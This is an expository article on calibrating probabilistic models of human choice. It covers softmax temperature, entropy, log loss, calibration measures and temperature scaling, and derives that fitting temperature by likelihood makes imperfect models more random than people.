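# Calibrating models of human choice: minimising negative log-likelihood or matching human response variability

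## Probabilistic models of choice: logits, temperature, entropy and log loss

A probabilistic model of choice takes a description of a situation in which a person must pick one of a few options, and returns a probability for each option. The person might be choosing between two gambles, picking from a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, or assigning a photograph to a category. The model returns probabilities because different people answer the same question differently, and the same person sometimes gives a different answer when asked again. Out of a hundred people, ninety might choose one option and ten the other. Psychologists and economists have long built such models with only a handful of adjustable numbers, but many recent models are neural networks with millions or billions of them.

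Researchers can use a model of this kind to forecast how likely a participant is to choose each option on the next trial, given everything the participant has seen and done so far. They can also run the model in place of a participant, generating artificial choices by drawing from its probabilities. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, list simulation and parameter estimation among the main uses of models in psychology. Simulation produces "fake" data, which researchers then analyse much like real data. Parameter estimation means searching for the parameter values that best account for people's actual choices.

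The same model is often used both to predict people's choices and to simulate participants. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, fitted CORE, a small model of memory and learning, to about seven million choices from 137 psychological experiments. They measured how well it predicted 597,873 further choices, then used it to simulate participants in some of those experiments. The simulated data reproduced 50 of 67 behavioural effects from the original studies. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, used Centaur, an existing language model further trained on human choices from 160 experiments, in place of people throughout a search for new theories. Centaur simulated 25 participants per experiment, choosing between pairs of products. They used human data only afterwards, to test the resulting theories.

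A model that predicts people's choices well can still be poor at generating them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines, one paying out on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, which swap payout rates after trial 50. A model that repeats the previous choice with a fixed probability predicts an adaptive player reasonably well, because such a player mostly stays with the same machine, and its errors come mainly at the switch. But when the model plays on its own, it tends to stay with its machine after the swap because its rule ignores reward. This failure requires a sequence of trials. A simpler failure, making choices too random or not random enough, can arise even with a single isolated choice.

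### From logits to probabilities

Most of these models first compute a raw score for each option, the logit. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative, and a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. With logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ options, the probability of option $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a positive number that divides every logit. At $T = 1$ the logits go in unchanged. Here is what three temperatures do to three options with logits 2, 1 and 0 (the last column holds the entropy, defined below):

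| Temperature | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.02 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. With two options, the probability of the favoured option is therefore $1/(1 + e^{-g/T})$, where $g$ is the gap between the two logits. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.731 at $T = 1$.

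Psychologists usually write the same rule with the inverse temperature, $\beta = 1/T$. In one of the learning models that Wilson and Collins describe, the participant keeps a running estimate of what each slot machine pays, and the softmax multiplies those estimates by $\beta$. If the estimates are 0.8 and 0.2 and $\beta$ is 5, the scaled estimates differ by 3, and the model picks the machine with the higher estimate with probability 0.95. The choice is completely random at $\beta = 0$, and the probability of picking the machine with the higher estimate approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows.

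Changing the temperature never changes which option ranks first. Dividing all logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so the model's accuracy, meaning the share of answers that match its top choice, also stays the same. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) stressed this property in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where they proposed temperature as a way to correct the probabilities of image and text classifiers. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that a change of temperature is the only linear adjustment of the logits that preserves the top choice whatever the logits are. They also point out that a researcher who has only the probabilities can still apply a temperature $T$ by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one.

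### Entropy

The standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and so of how random a single draw from them will be, is the entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A fair coin has an entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, the maximum for two options. Entropy falls to 0.325 nats if people split 90 to 10, and to zero if everyone chooses the same option.

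For a single choice, entropy rises with temperature. Mattei and Loureiro give a short proof. They differentiate the entropy with respect to the inverse temperature and obtain

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta \, \mathrm{Var}(z)$$

where the variance is that of the logit of an option drawn from the model's own probabilities. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if all the options tie. Outside that case, raising $\beta$ lowers the entropy and raising $T$ increases it. At the extremes, a temperature near zero puts all the probability on the top choice, and a very high one gives each of the $K$ options $1/K$.

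A higher temperature can make a whole text less random, even though it makes each single choice more random. Language models write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and their users normally apply the temperature separately at each token. Mattei and Loureiro constructed a two-token model in which this reversal happens. Its first token slightly favours a branch where the second token is almost a coin flip, while the other branch has a nearly certain continuation. Raising the temperature makes the model take the predictable branch more often, and over some range of temperatures this outweighs the randomness added elsewhere. The reversal cannot happen when the answer is one token, such as the letter of an option.

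### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a model has assigned probabilities and the people have now chosen. The usual score is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which also goes by the names log loss and cross-entropy. It is the average, over $n$ observed choices, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person took:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i(y_i)$$

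Here $y_i$ is the choice on trial $i$, and a lower loss is better. The loss is 0.223 nats for a choice to which the model gave probability 0.8, and 1.609 nats for one to which it gave 0.2. Two of the former and one of the latter average 0.685, barely better than the 0.693 of a model that assigns 0.5 to each of two options on every trial. A single miss can therefore cancel most of the gain from two hits, and a miss at 0.99 confidence has a loss of 4.6 nats.

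Binz and Schulz report a total loss of 262,572 nats for CORE on their 597,873 test choices, or about 0.44 per choice, which is what a model would score if it always gave the chosen option a probability of 0.64. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained language models of various sizes on the data behind Centaur. This training reduced the loss of one model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.731 nats to 0.528, and their eight main models scored between 0.509 and 0.537. The figures from the two papers are not directly comparable because the experiments differ, and the number of options may differ too. Pure guessing among $K$ options gives a loss of $\ln K$, which is 0.69 for two options and 1.39 for four.

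All these scores come from held-out data, meaning choices not used to fit the model. Otherwise, a flexible model can score well by fitting noise in its training set. Binz and Schulz found a mild case of this. A variant of CORE that reads word fragments instead of speech sounds fitted the training choices better than the original but predicted the held-out ones worse. They had held out whole experimental sessions, up to a hundred per study. *Centaur* (2024), which introduced the stand-in model, likewise averaged log-likelihoods over the responses of held-out participants.

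The same procedure can pick a temperature. Guo and colleagues freeze the trained network, try different values of $T$, and keep the one with the lowest NLL on held-out data, which is the likelihood-fitted temperature. Many simulation studies skip this step. Binz and Schulz, Jagadish and colleagues, and Namazova and colleagues all drew artificial choices at a temperature of 1. This default is not quite neutral, because the training of CORE and Centaur had already lowered NLL. At $T = 1$, the artificial participants are therefore roughly as random as fitting by likelihood made them.

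### Why log loss rewards honesty

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a penalty $S(x, Q)$ to a forecaster who stated the probabilities $Q$ before seeing the outcome $x$. Suppose the outcomes follow the probabilities $P$. The rule is proper if stating $Q = P$ gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other $Q$ gives a higher one. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, trace the early applications to weather forecasting and to the theory of subjective probability in the 1950s. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write that proper scoring rules are meant to encourage forecasters to be careful and honest.

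Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the penalty is one minus the probability given to the outcome. If people pick an option 90% of the time and the forecaster states $q$ for it, the expected penalty is $0.9 - 0.8q$. This is lowest at $q = 1$, so the forecaster does best by exaggerating. Accuracy is proper, but any $q$ above 0.5 gets the same score. It therefore cannot distinguish an accurate probability from an exaggerated one, and is useless for choosing a temperature.

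Log loss is strictly proper. The proof needs the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P_k \ln \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

If people split 0.9 to 0.1 and the model says 0.7 to 0.3, the divergence from people to model is 0.116 nats. (In the other direction it is 0.154; the measure is not symmetric.) It is never negative, and it is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ coincide. The argument then takes two lines:

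$$-\sum_k P_k \ln Q_k = H(P) + D(P \,\|\, Q)$$

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) \ge 0, \ \text{with equality only if} \ Q = P$$

The left-hand side of the first line is the expected log loss. The entropy $H(P)$ depends only on people's choice probabilities, which the model cannot change, so the loss is lowest when the divergence is zero. This happens when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. In the example, the entropy is 0.325 and the divergence is 0.116, so the expected loss is 0.441. Even a perfect model would have an expected loss of 0.325, because people's choices are partly unpredictable.

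For two options, the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), splits as log loss does, into $p(1-p)$ from the variability in people's choices and $(p-q)^2$ from the model's error. With the same numbers, these terms are 0.09 and 0.04.

The proof assumes that $Q$ can be any set of probabilities, chosen separately for each item. When a model's logits are fixed and only its temperature can be adjusted, its probabilities are far more constrained.

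### A running example

In an artificial example, every item has two options, and people pick the popular one 90% of the time. A model favours the popular option on 80% of items and the unpopular one on the other 20%. The gap between its two logits is always 1, so its scores can't be used to tell which items it has right.

On the items where the model favours the popular option, its top choice matches 90% of individual answers. On the others it matches 10%. Its accuracy on individual answers is therefore

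$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

Changing the temperature does not alter that figure or reverse the model's preference on the 20% of items where it favours the wrong option. The temperature sets only the probability of the top choice. Because the gap is the same for every item, so is this probability, which can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

The model can assign only one probability to its top choice, and there is a case for either 0.74 or 0.90. The top choice matches a person's answer 74% of the time. People choose their own favourite 90% of the time, so artificial participants set to 0.90 would be exactly as consistent as real ones.

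## What it means for a neural network to be calibrated

The argument for 0.74 depends on calibration, an idea from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain, about 30% of the days for which she gave 30%, and so on. A single dry day after an 80% forecast does not mean she is miscalibrated. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were a little low.

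For neural networks, researchers usually ask only about the top choice. Write $\hat y$ for the top choice, $\hat p$ for the model's confidence in it, and $y$ for the correct answer. The model has confidence calibration if, for every value $c$,

$$P(y = \hat y \mid \hat p = c) = c$$

If a model is calibrated, about eighty of every hundred top choices it makes with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The model is overconfident if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are. Exam questions usually have one correct answer, but what counts as correct is less obvious when people disagree. In the running example, a choice is correct if it matches the answer of a person picked at random.

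### Groups of items and the base rate

Calibration is a property of groups of items. In the running example, a model that gives its top choice a probability of 0.74 has perfect confidence calibration because that choice matches 74% of people's answers across all items. On any single item, however, it matches either 90% or 10% of their answers.

Calibrated models are also easy to construct. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) proved in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* that a model is calibrated if it sorts items into groups, in any way, and predicts for each item the actual proportions of outcomes in its group. Groups fine enough to capture everything that matters about an item give the ideal model, while a single group for all items gives a model that always predicts the base rates.

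Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A second forecaster announces 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts identify the days when rain is more likely. Her log loss is therefore lower, at 0.325 nats per day compared with 0.611 for the first forecaster.

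Log loss can do this because it is the sum of a calibration loss and a refinement loss. Both depend on how often each answer is correct among the items to which a model gave the same probabilities. The calibration loss is the average divergence from these actual proportions to the stated probabilities. The refinement loss is what would remain if the model stated the actual proportions instead. In a ten-item example with three possible answers, Silva Filho and colleagues split a log loss of 1.12 nats into a calibration loss of 0.29 and a refinement loss of 0.83. The best possible model would still lose 0.64 nats on those items, so 0.19 of the refinement loss comes from giving the same probabilities to items whose true probabilities differ.

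Changing the temperature can affect only the calibration loss. Two items have identical probabilities after the change if and only if they did before, so the model gets no better at telling items apart.

### Classwise and full calibration

Confidence calibration is a weak requirement. Suppose a model sorts photographs into cats and dogs, always with a confidence of 0.8. Of the 100 photographs it labels "cat", 90 show cats, and of the 100 it labels "dog", 70 show dogs. It labels 160 of the 200 correctly, or 80%, so the model is confidence-calibrated. But its confidence should have been 0.9 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog". *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) points out that a confidence-calibrated model's confidence can be badly wrong in this way for every category it predicts.

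Classwise calibration rules this out. It requires that, for every option $k$ and every probability $q$,

$$P(y = k \mid p_k = q) = q$$

so that photographs given a 0.8 chance of being a cat are cats 80% of the time. Full calibration, also called multiclass calibration, looks at the whole list of probabilities at once. Among all items for which the model returned the list $q = (q_1, \dots, q_K)$, the correct answers must occur in exactly those proportions:

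$$P(y = k \mid p = q) = q_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an example with three options that passes the first two tests and fails the last. The model returns six different lists of probabilities, each equally often. Every row below is one list, with the actual proportion for each option in brackets:

| Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
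| 0.1 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.7) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| 0.3 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| 0.3 (0.4) | 0.6 (0.5) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| 0.6 (0.7) | 0.1 (0.0) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| 0.6 (0.5) | 0.3 (0.4) | 0.1 (0.1) |

The network's confidence is always 0.6, and its top choice is correct 60% of the time on average. The first option gets a probability of 0.1 in the first two rows, where it is correct 20% and 0% of the time, which averages to 10%. The same holds for the other options and probabilities. But in every row, the full list of predicted probabilities differs from the actual frequencies.

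With only two options, classwise and full calibration are the same thing. Confidence calibration is not equivalent to them, as the cats and dogs example shows, although Silva Filho and colleagues and Vaicenavicius and colleagues both write that all three coincide in this case. Full calibration implies the other two, but classwise calibration does not in general imply confidence calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a model with perfect classwise calibration whose top choices at confidence 0.4 are correct only 35% of the time.

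In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) adjusted the temperature of an image classifier until a statistical test at the 1% level no longer rejected confidence calibration. The same kind of test still firmly rejected classwise calibration. The network's probabilities were consistently too high for one category and too low for another, and a single temperature cannot correct both.

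Whether the probabilities of the less likely options matter depends on the use. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a car whose classifier is 90% sure that the road ahead is empty. Its confidence is the same whether it assigns the other 10% to a pedestrian or an animal, but the difference matters a good deal. The same issue arises with simulated participants, because researchers sample choices from the model's full distribution, including the less likely options.

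### Expected calibration error

Exact confidence values rarely repeat, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n} \, \bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. An invented example with 100 predictions:

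| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The ECE is $0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.07$, often written as 7%.

This figure depends on how the predictions are binned. With all 100 predictions in one bin, the mean confidence is 0.83, the accuracy is 0.80 and the ECE is only 0.03, because underconfidence in the lowest row cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work showing that ECE tends to understate miscalibration for this kind of reason, and reports the Brier score alongside ECE.

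Narrow bins, by contrast, are noisy. With 20 predictions at a confidence of 0.65, a calibrated model would get 13 right on average, but it could easily get 15 by chance. (Chance is a harder explanation to accept for the last row, which has 6 misses where a calibrated model would average 2.) Even a perfectly calibrated model will therefore usually have an ECE above zero. Kull and colleagues allowed for this in their test by drawing 10,000 sets of artificial answers from the network's own probabilities, so that the network was calibrated for those answers by construction. Only 170 of those sets gave a higher ECE than the real answers.

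Some researchers use bins of equal width, as in the table, and others use bins with equal numbers of predictions. *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, 2021) replaces both with overlapping bins that a prediction can partly belong to. The calibration error then changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, so an optimiser can reduce it directly, for example by adjusting the temperature.

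ECE has two other faults that changing the bins can't fix. It usually measures calibration only for the top choice, so the six-row model above has an ECE of zero. It also isn't a proper scoring rule, and a model that always returns the base rates has an ECE of zero too.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the standard way to fix a miscalibrated network. Researchers run a calibration set of labelled items that were not used in training through the trained network and store the logits. They then find the temperature that, when the stored logits are divided by it, minimises the negative log-likelihood of the labels, and they divide all later logits by the same temperature.

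Mattei and Loureiro show that NLL is a convex function of the inverse temperature, so the search has no false minima, and simple methods such as repeatedly halving an interval work well. The search fails if the network gets every item in the calibration set right, because greater confidence then always lowers the loss and the best temperature is zero. With a small calibration set, perfect accuracy may just be luck, and the resulting model is far too confident. One safeguard they mention is to forbid temperatures below 1.

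Mattei and Loureiro trace the method to the statistician D. R. Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities for a yes-or-no event were calibrated. Cox fitted what is now called the inverse temperature and checked whether it differed from 1. He wrote that if it is above 1, the probabilities "show the right general pattern of variation, but do not vary enough". A value below 1 means that they vary too much. Medical researchers still use versions of this test. When Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling for neural networks in 2017, they wrote that they knew of no earlier use of it for calibration.

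"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" became famous for finding that the networks of its time could be more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. LeNet, a small design from the 1990s, was fairly well calibrated on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%. A much deeper and more accurate network, a ResNet with 110 layers, was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 16.53%. Temperature scaling reduced this to 1.26%. Increasing depth or width made calibration worse, as did weakening the penalty on large weights.

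Guo and colleagues suggest an explanation. Once a large network classifies nearly all of its training items correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. That extra confidence is misplaced on new items, so NLL rises on them, even though accuracy can keep improving. In one of their training runs, the error rate on new photographs fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting to NLL.

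### The only linear rescaling that keeps the top choice

Guo and colleagues also tried two corrections with more parameters than temperature scaling. Vector scaling gives every option its own multiplier and added constant. It did about as well as temperature scaling, because the fitted multipliers came out nearly equal. Matrix scaling computes each new logit from all the old ones, which takes 10,100 parameters for 100 categories. It overfitted the calibration set and raised the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 25.49%. Kull and colleagues later found that such methods often beat temperature scaling with suitable penalties on the extra parameters.

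But these methods can change which option comes first, and so change the model's accuracy. The 2026 theorem of Mattei and Loureiro shows that this is unavoidable. A linear rescaling turns the list of logits $z$ into $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a list of constants. If it never changes the top choice, for any $z$, then it must have the form

$$Wz + b = \beta z + (\alpha \cdot z + \gamma)\mathbf{1}$$

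with $\beta > 0$. The bracket is a single number added to every logit, and the softmax ignores it. Only the multiplication by $\beta$ is left, which is a change of temperature.

Ties show why. If all logits are zero, every option ties for first place. They must still tie afterwards, so the constants in $b$ are all equal. Now suppose options $i$ and $j$ tie for first place while the rest have lower logits. These two must also still tie afterwards, whatever the lower logits happen to be. The difference between their new logits can therefore depend only on the difference between their old ones, and must equal $c_{ij}(z_i - z_j)$ for some number $c_{ij}$. With a third option $k$, the differences have to add up:

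$$c_{ij}(z_i - z_j) + c_{jk}(z_j - z_k) = c_{ik}(z_i - z_k)$$

This holds for all logits only if the three numbers are equal, so a single number multiplies every difference between logits. That number has to be positive, because a negative number would reverse the order.

Adding flexibility without changing the top choice requires a nonlinear correction, such as a second network that sets a separate temperature for each item. Researchers have proposed many of these corrections. Qian, Liang and Adams (2025) propose one in *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps*, but note that consistently outperforming temperature scaling remains difficult. They suspect this is because a single parameter very rarely overfits.

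### Current networks and language models

Image classifiers are no longer generally overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories, and found that the recent ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, a recent design, classified 86.2% of photographs correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. Correcting underconfidence requires a temperature below 1, so the safeguard of forbidding such temperatures would have prevented the correction for ConvNeXt.

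The repair also depends on new items resembling the calibration set. When Hekler and colleagues fitted the temperature on clean photographs and tested on heavily corrupted ones, the ECE of EVA, another recent design, was 0.034 higher than with no correction. The ImageNet pattern also did not hold for medical images, where the convolutional designs, including the old ResNet, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers.

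Language models start out well calibrated and lose much of it later. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and hold conversations. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared both versions of six openly available models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects:

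| Model | Base accuracy | Base ECE | Post-trained accuracy | Post-trained ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 0.07 | 69.1% | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 0.06 | 79.3% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 0.04 | 73.0% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 0.04 | 83.2% | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 0.06 | 58.1% | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 0.10 | 74.5% | 0.25 |

Every model was more accurate but less well calibrated after post-training. The post-trained models' figures are for questions in the usual chat format, but the format accounts for little of the increase in expected calibration error (ECE). On average, post-training alone added 0.131 to the ECE, and the chat format added another 0.027. These errors aren't comparable with those for image classifiers, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues binned the probabilities of all four options, not just the top one.

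Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the comparison to free-form answers. They sampled many answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris" and "It's Paris"), and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models post-trained with reinforcement learning were not, and neither were base models that wrote out their reasoning first.

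Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the training loss. If a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, a simple adjustment would lower its log loss, and long training should find adjustments that are easy to learn. This adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict its answer before it starts writing, which it usually can't do when the answer depends on a page of reasoning still to come. They proved parts of this argument and treat the rest as a conjecture that their experiments support.

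Post-training optimises goals other than log loss, and some of them reward confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) examined reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. The models it tested on competition mathematics all had an ECE above 0.3, and this training made them more overconfident.

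### Matching mean confidence to accuracy

Minimising NLL is not the only way to choose a temperature. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, proposed choosing the $T$ at which the average confidence on the calibration set equals the accuracy there:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k \, p_{ik}(T) = \text{accuracy}$$

Here $p_{ik}(T)$ is the probability of option $k$ on item $i$ at temperature $T$. The right-hand side is the accuracy, which does not change with temperature. The left-hand side falls steadily from 1 towards $1/K$ as the temperature rises, so exactly one temperature satisfies the equation whenever the accuracy lies between those limits. The equation is justified because every calibrated model must satisfy it. However, a model can satisfy it without being calibrated, since overconfidence on some items can cancel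 underconfidence on others.

Minimising NLL and expectation consistency give nearly the same temperatures on real image classifiers. Clarté and colleagues report temperatures of 1.37 with NLL and 1.38 with expectation consistency for one network, and 2.14 and 2.28 for the network with the largest correction. For that second network, the ECE fell from 19.9% to 5.3% with NLL and to 4.8% with expectation consistency. They found that the two temperatures could differ by around 30% on artificial data whose true probabilities did not follow the softmax curve the model assumed, and that expectation consistency gave the lower ECE there.

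A small calculation shows how they differ. Suppose a model chooses between two options. On half of the items, its logits differ by 1 and it is right 70% of the time. On the other half, they differ by 3 and it is right 80% of the time.

| Method | Temperature | Confidence at gap 1 | Confidence at gap 3 | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation consistency | 1.68 | 0.644 | 0.856 | 0.750 |
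| Minimum NLL | 1.94 | 0.626 | 0.825 | 0.725 |

Expectation consistency matches the overall accuracy of 0.75 exactly, with errors of 0.056 in opposite directions on the two halves. Minimising NLL also matches two averages, but gives more weight to items with large gaps. It therefore gets closer to the true 0.80 on those items, but its mean confidence is too low. Its ECE is slightly lower here, 0.049 against 0.056, so neither method is always better on that measure.

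The running example has only one gap, so both methods must give the same temperature, 0.96. At that temperature, the top choice has a probability of 0.74.

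## Why fitting the temperature by likelihood makes an inaccurate model too random

In the running example, the temperature with the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) gives the model's top choice a probability of 0.74. People pick their own favourite 90% of the time, so artificial participants at this temperature are less consistent than real ones. Under mild conditions, the same happens with every imperfect model. At the likelihood-fitted temperature, the model's choices have a higher average entropy than people's choices. The difference exactly equals the model's misfit, which is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from people's response distributions to the model's probabilities.

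### The temperature at which loss equals entropy

The algebra is easiest with the inverse temperature $\beta = 1/T$. If item $i$ has logits $z_{i1}, \dots, z_{iK}$, the logarithm of the softmax probability of option $k$ is

$$\ln p_i(k) = \beta z_{ik} - \ln Z_i, \qquad Z_i = e^{\beta z_{i1}} + \dots + e^{\beta z_{iK}}$$

With $y_i$ for the option the person chose, the loss over $n$ choices is therefore

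$$\mathrm{NLL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(\ln Z_i - \beta z_{i y_i}\bigr)$$

At its lowest point, the slope of this curve is zero. The second term contributes minus the logit of the chosen option to the slope. The first contributes

$$\frac{d \ln Z_i}{d\beta} = \sum_k \frac{e^{\beta z_{ik}}}{Z_i}\, z_{ik} = \sum_k p_i(k)\, z_{ik}$$

which is the average logit of an option drawn from the model's own probabilities. Together they give

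$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{NLL}}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Bigl(\sum_k p_i(k)\, z_{ik} - z_{i y_i}\Bigr)$$

The slope is zero when simulated choices have the same average logit as real ones. In the running example, the top choice can have a logit of 1 and the other option a logit of 0, so the average logit of a set of answers is the share that match the top choice. 74% of people's answers match it, so the slope is zero when 74% of the simulated answers do too.

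One more substitution brings in the entropy. The first equation says that $z_{ik} = (\ln p_i(k) + \ln Z_i)/\beta$. When this replaces both logits in the slope, the $\ln Z_i$ terms cancel, and what remains is

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{NLL}}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\bigl(\mathrm{NLL} - \bar H\bigr)$$

where $\bar H$ is the model's mean predictive entropy, the entropy of its probabilities for each item averaged over the items. Mattei and Loureiro prove this formula as part of their first proposition. At the likelihood-fitted temperature, then, the mean entropy equals the NLL. Put differently, the model has the same loss on the real answers as it would have, on average, on answers drawn from its own probabilities.

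The sign of the slope also shows whether to raise or lower $\beta$. In the running example at $T = 1$, the loss is 0.573 nats and the entropy is 0.582 nats. Because the loss is lower, the slope is negative, and a slightly higher $\beta$ (a lower temperature) improves the forecast. For an overconfident model, the loss is higher than the entropy, so the temperature has to rise.

Guo and colleagues had already noted this match between entropy and NLL in 2017, in the caption of a supplementary figure. They tracked a network as it trained on the CIFAR-100 photographs. As training went on, the entropy of its uncorrected probabilities fell, and the temperature needed to correct them rose. After the correction, entropy and NLL on the validation photographs coincided.

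Guo and colleagues also tested other networks. After temperature scaling, LeNet misclassified 45% of the CIFAR-100 test photographs and had an NLL of 1.66 nats. The most accurate network, a ResNet variant, misclassified 25% and had an NLL of 0.86 nats. Each network's mean entropy must have been close to its NLL, because Guo and colleagues had fitted the temperatures on similar photographs. LeNet's probabilities were therefore much more spread out than the ResNet variant's, although both networks were tested on the same labelled photographs.

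### Splitting the loss into human entropy and misfit

The second half of the argument concerns the loss itself. Suppose that people choose among the options of item $i$ with probabilities $P_i$, and the model's probabilities are $Q_i$. The expected log loss on the answer of a randomly chosen person is $H(P_i) + D(P_i \,\|\, Q_i)$, by the same identity that makes log loss proper. Averaging over items gives

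$$\text{expected NLL} = \text{mean human entropy} + \text{misfit}$$

This is true at any temperature, and changing the temperature changes only the misfit. At the likelihood-fitted temperature, the left-hand side also equals the model's mean entropy, so

$$\text{mean model entropy} = \text{mean human entropy} + \text{misfit}$$

The misfit is zero if the model's probabilities equal people's response distribution on every item and positive otherwise, so any other model is more random than people on average after fitting. Avitan and Golan (2025) mention this effect in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* when they explain why they chose a different target for their vision models. They write that standard calibration "increases predictive entropy in less accurate models".

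The same conclusion follows from a result that Guo and colleagues prove in their supplement. Among all the ways of assigning probabilities to every item's options that give the same average logit as the observed answers, temperature scaling picks the one with the highest entropy. With enough data, people's true choice probabilities also give that average logit, because the observed answers came from those probabilities. The fitted model must therefore be at least as random as people are.

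"Inaccurate" here refers to the model's probabilities, so a model can have the right top choice on every item and still be too random. Suppose that people split 95 to 5 on half of the items and 65 to 35 on the rest, and that a model gives the popular option the higher logit by the same gap on every item. Its top choice matches 80% of answers overall, so the fitted probability of that choice is 0.80 on every item and the entropy is 0.500 nats. People's mean entropy is only 0.423 nats. The extra 0.077 nats comes entirely from the model giving the same probabilities to the nearly unanimous items and the divided ones.

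### The same people, three models

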